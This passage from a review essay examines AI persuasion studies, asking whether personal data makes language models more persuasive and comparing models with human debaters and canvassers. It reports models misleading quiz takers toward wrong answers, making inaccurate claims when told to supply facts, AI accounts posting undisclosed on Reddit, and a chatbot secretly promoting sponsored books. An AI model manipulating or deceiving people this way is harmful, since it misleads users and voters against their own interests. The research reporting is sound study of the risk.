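Later experiments strongly support one half of Salvi's result. Language models now out-persuade people in written conversation, even people who are very good at it, but personal data seems to add little. Salvi warned publicly that cheap, tailored persuasion could sway voters at scale, and said online platforms should act against it. If models are more persuasive than people but tailoring doesn't make them more so, keeping personal data away from models would do little to protect voters.

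### How much does personalization add?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran by far the largest test. Their three experiments covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to persuade them of it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven exchanges. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

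The researchers tried three ways of using information about the participant:

- They added it to the model's instructions. The model saw the person's first rating and their written reason for it, but no demographic facts.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that had worked well, about half of which came with personal data. The data now also included age, gender, education, ideology, party and four other items.
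- They had a model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. In the personalized version, the second model had the same personal data to go on.

Overall, personalization raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method gained more than one point. The effect is probably real, since the interval excludes zero, but other changes to the models did far more:

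| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalization, all three methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A second model picking the replies (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.34 points, and the effect of personalization was about a twentieth of that. The journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), also lists personalization among the smaller effects.

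Salvi's explanation for GPT-4's success was that it chose different arguments for different people. One of the instructions in these experiments was to use a similar strategy, connecting the model's position with the listener's core moral values. Models given this instruction did significantly worse than models simply told to be persuasive.

### Why was Salvi's effect so much larger?

In Salvi's debates, personalized GPT-4 moved people over 0.14 points further towards its side than generic GPT-4 did, which is more than 3.5% of the scale's range. In the British experiments, the gap was 0.43% of the range, less than an eighth as large. This comparison is rough, because Salvi used one answer on a five-point scale, a much cruder measure than the British experiments' average of three ratings from 0 to 100.

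Sample size is probably a large part of the explanation. If changes of opinion varied about as much with generic GPT-4 as with the personalized version, a comparison of two groups of 150 people has a margin of error of about 0.27 points, or almost 7% of the scale. An experiment of that size can reach statistical significance only when its estimate is large. If the true benefit is small, experiments that find a significant one will mostly have overestimated it by chance. Salvi's design would need over 70,000 people in each group to detect a benefit of 0.43% reliably.

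The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since Salvi's interval for the benefit of personal data left room for a very small effect.

The unequal instructions in Salvi's experiment probably mattered too. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to be persuasive whether or not they had personal data, so the data were the only difference.

Personal data may also be more useful in Salvi's format. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at a time, so picking the right argument mattered a lot. A model with more room can offer several arguments and let the listener respond to whichever one appeals. Salvi's participants also argued for assigned sides, which revealed little about what they thought. The British participants discussed their own opinions, so even a model without personal data could learn what mattered to them during the conversation. These explanations are plausible,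 but neither experiment tested them.

Differences in the data and the models explain less. The first of the three British methods left out demographic facts, but the other two included several of Salvi's six and increased persuasion about as little. The 19 models ranged from small open-source ones to GPT-4.5, so the researchers probably didn't just pick models that were bad at tailoring. After their null result with static messages, Hackenburg and Margetts had hoped tailoring would help more in dialogue. The larger experiments found only a tiny benefit there.

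Salvi's experiment therefore most likely overestimated how much personal data helped GPT-4 persuade people, because of both chance and unequal instructions. Repeating his debates with several thousand people and matching instructions would show whether the short format allows a larger effect.

### Donations and Reddit

Two other studies tested personalization outside political conversations with paid participants, and neither gives clear support for a large benefit.

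In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, people read short posts from six cancer charities and could share a 10-cent bonus among the charities. GPT-4.5 and human writers tailored some of the posts to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, the average tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus, significantly more than the 11.1% for the average generic post.

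That gain covers human and AI posts together, and it's not clear that GPT-4.5 contributed much to it. The researchers used the same AI posts in both experiments but changed the human writers, who in the second experiment were members of the public writing for people like themselves. Readers also found the tailored and generic AI posts about equally persuasive, rating them 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7 on average. The experiment didn't find a reliable difference between human and AI tailoring either, so it leaves the question open.

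*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a field experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters give a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers used AI-powered accounts to reply to posts. For the personalized replies, a language model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. The University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the experiment, but it led to an ethical dispute because the researchers didn't tell users about it while it was running.

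Personalized comments earned a delta 18.0% of the time and generic ones 16.8%. With 478 posts split between three conditions, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 percentage points, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. It avoids one weakness of Salvi's experiment by using real discussions that people had started themselves. It also tested the more realistic case in which a persuader has to guess the personal facts, presumably getting some wrong.

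### Are language models more persuasive than people?

At the end of 2025, the published studies showed no overall advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Of the seven studies, only Salvi's had used personalization, so the meta-analysis provided no independent test of personalization. It excluded studies without human persuaders, such as Hackenburg and Margetts's.

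This average is weak evidence about current chatbots. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single static message, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Hölbling and colleagues also stopped searching for studies in May 2025, before the strongest evidence appeared.

One of their seven studies addressed a common objection to human baselines, that the people had little reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success. Participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong one. Neither of the two AI models in the study received personal data.

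When Claude tried to persuade quiz takers to give a particular answer, they gave it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human tried. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for a wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%) than when it argued for a right one (88.6% against 85.1%). This may be partly because people already got most questions right, which left less room to help them than to mislead them.

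The researchers originally called the paper *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. In the revised version, they conclude more cautiously that the advantage depends on the context. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not reliably beat the human persuaders overall, though it was better at misleading people. Its comparison with humans is weaker evidence than Claude's, because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

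The models' lead also shrank as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of the humans and lost around one point with each question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and had lost its lead by the end. Human persuaders stayed equally effective throughout. The models became less persuasive mainly when they argued for wrong answers. After people had firmly rejected a false claim from Claude, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People who had rejected a human's false claim were about as willing to follow that person as before.

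So the decline may have more to do with people catching the AI in false claims than with people tiring of AI. Political conversations have no answer key, and a false claim about immigration is harder to spot than a wrong answer in a quiz, so it would be a mistake to count on the same decline there.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

The strongest evidence that AI can out-persuade people comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments of 2026, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the four experiments measured opinions on British policy issues from 0 to 100. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human side was also much stronger than in Salvi's experiment:

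| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues known a week ahead | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours with the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |

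All five leads are statistically significant. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, picked the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, 43 of them could practice against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages to roughly match the debaters' (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. With these limits, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted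 for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is only a correlation, but it fits the 2025 experiments, in which an instruction to supply information worked best.

There is no sign that personal data contributed to any of this. Hackenburg and colleagues describe instructing the AI to persuade with information, and they mention no facts about the listener. They also found that the AI was more persuasive than people on all ten issues and in nearly every group of listeners they examined.

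These results help explain why generic GPT-4 did not reliably beat people in Salvi's debates. The length limit kept it from overwhelming anyone with facts. That can't be the whole explanation, because even at human speed and length, the newer models moved opinions by nearly 10 points relative to the control group, about twice as far as ordinary people did. GPT-4 was also older and probably less persuasive than those models.

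In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children to get people to donate from a £1 bonus. Claude raised almost 15 pence more per person. AI comments had also beaten human ones by a wide margin on Reddit, but that comparison is much less convincing. *Can AI Change Your View?* used every direct reply to a post as its human baseline, however little effort went into it, while the AI drafted 16 replies each time and posted the best.

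### Could this sway voters?

Salvi measured opinions straight after the debate, but a campaign needs any change to last until people vote. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Much less remained in the follow-up to the 2026 experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

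Two points could still matter in a close election. But they came from conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Few undecided voters would give a campaign chatbot that much attention. However, a campaign could use a chatbot to contact the same person many times at little cost, and the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations on one issue add up.

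A focus on personal data could also distract from the more serious problem of inaccuracy. Instructing models to supply information made them more persuasive but made some of them less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of claims by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with others. In the 2026 experiments, listeners mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

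Salvi's later work suggests that platforms could use chatbots to steer people toward sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalog in which a fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% when a search engine listed them first. The study had no human salespeople, so it can't show that AI sells better than people.

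The experiment is also weak evidence for personalization. The chatbots often tailored their pitch for sponsored books, and people chose those books more often when they were pitched that way. But the researchers let the models choose their tactics, so they can't tell whether the tailoring caused people to pick the books. Adding caveats about the other books and describing them blandly were both more closely linked to people choosing sponsored books than tailoring was.

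Salvi and colleagues warn that the same abilities could be used for political microtargeting. They also tried warning people about the promotion and labeling the sponsored books, but the share who chose a sponsored book fell only to 55.5%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. If political persuasion works the same way, platforms will need to do more than label it.
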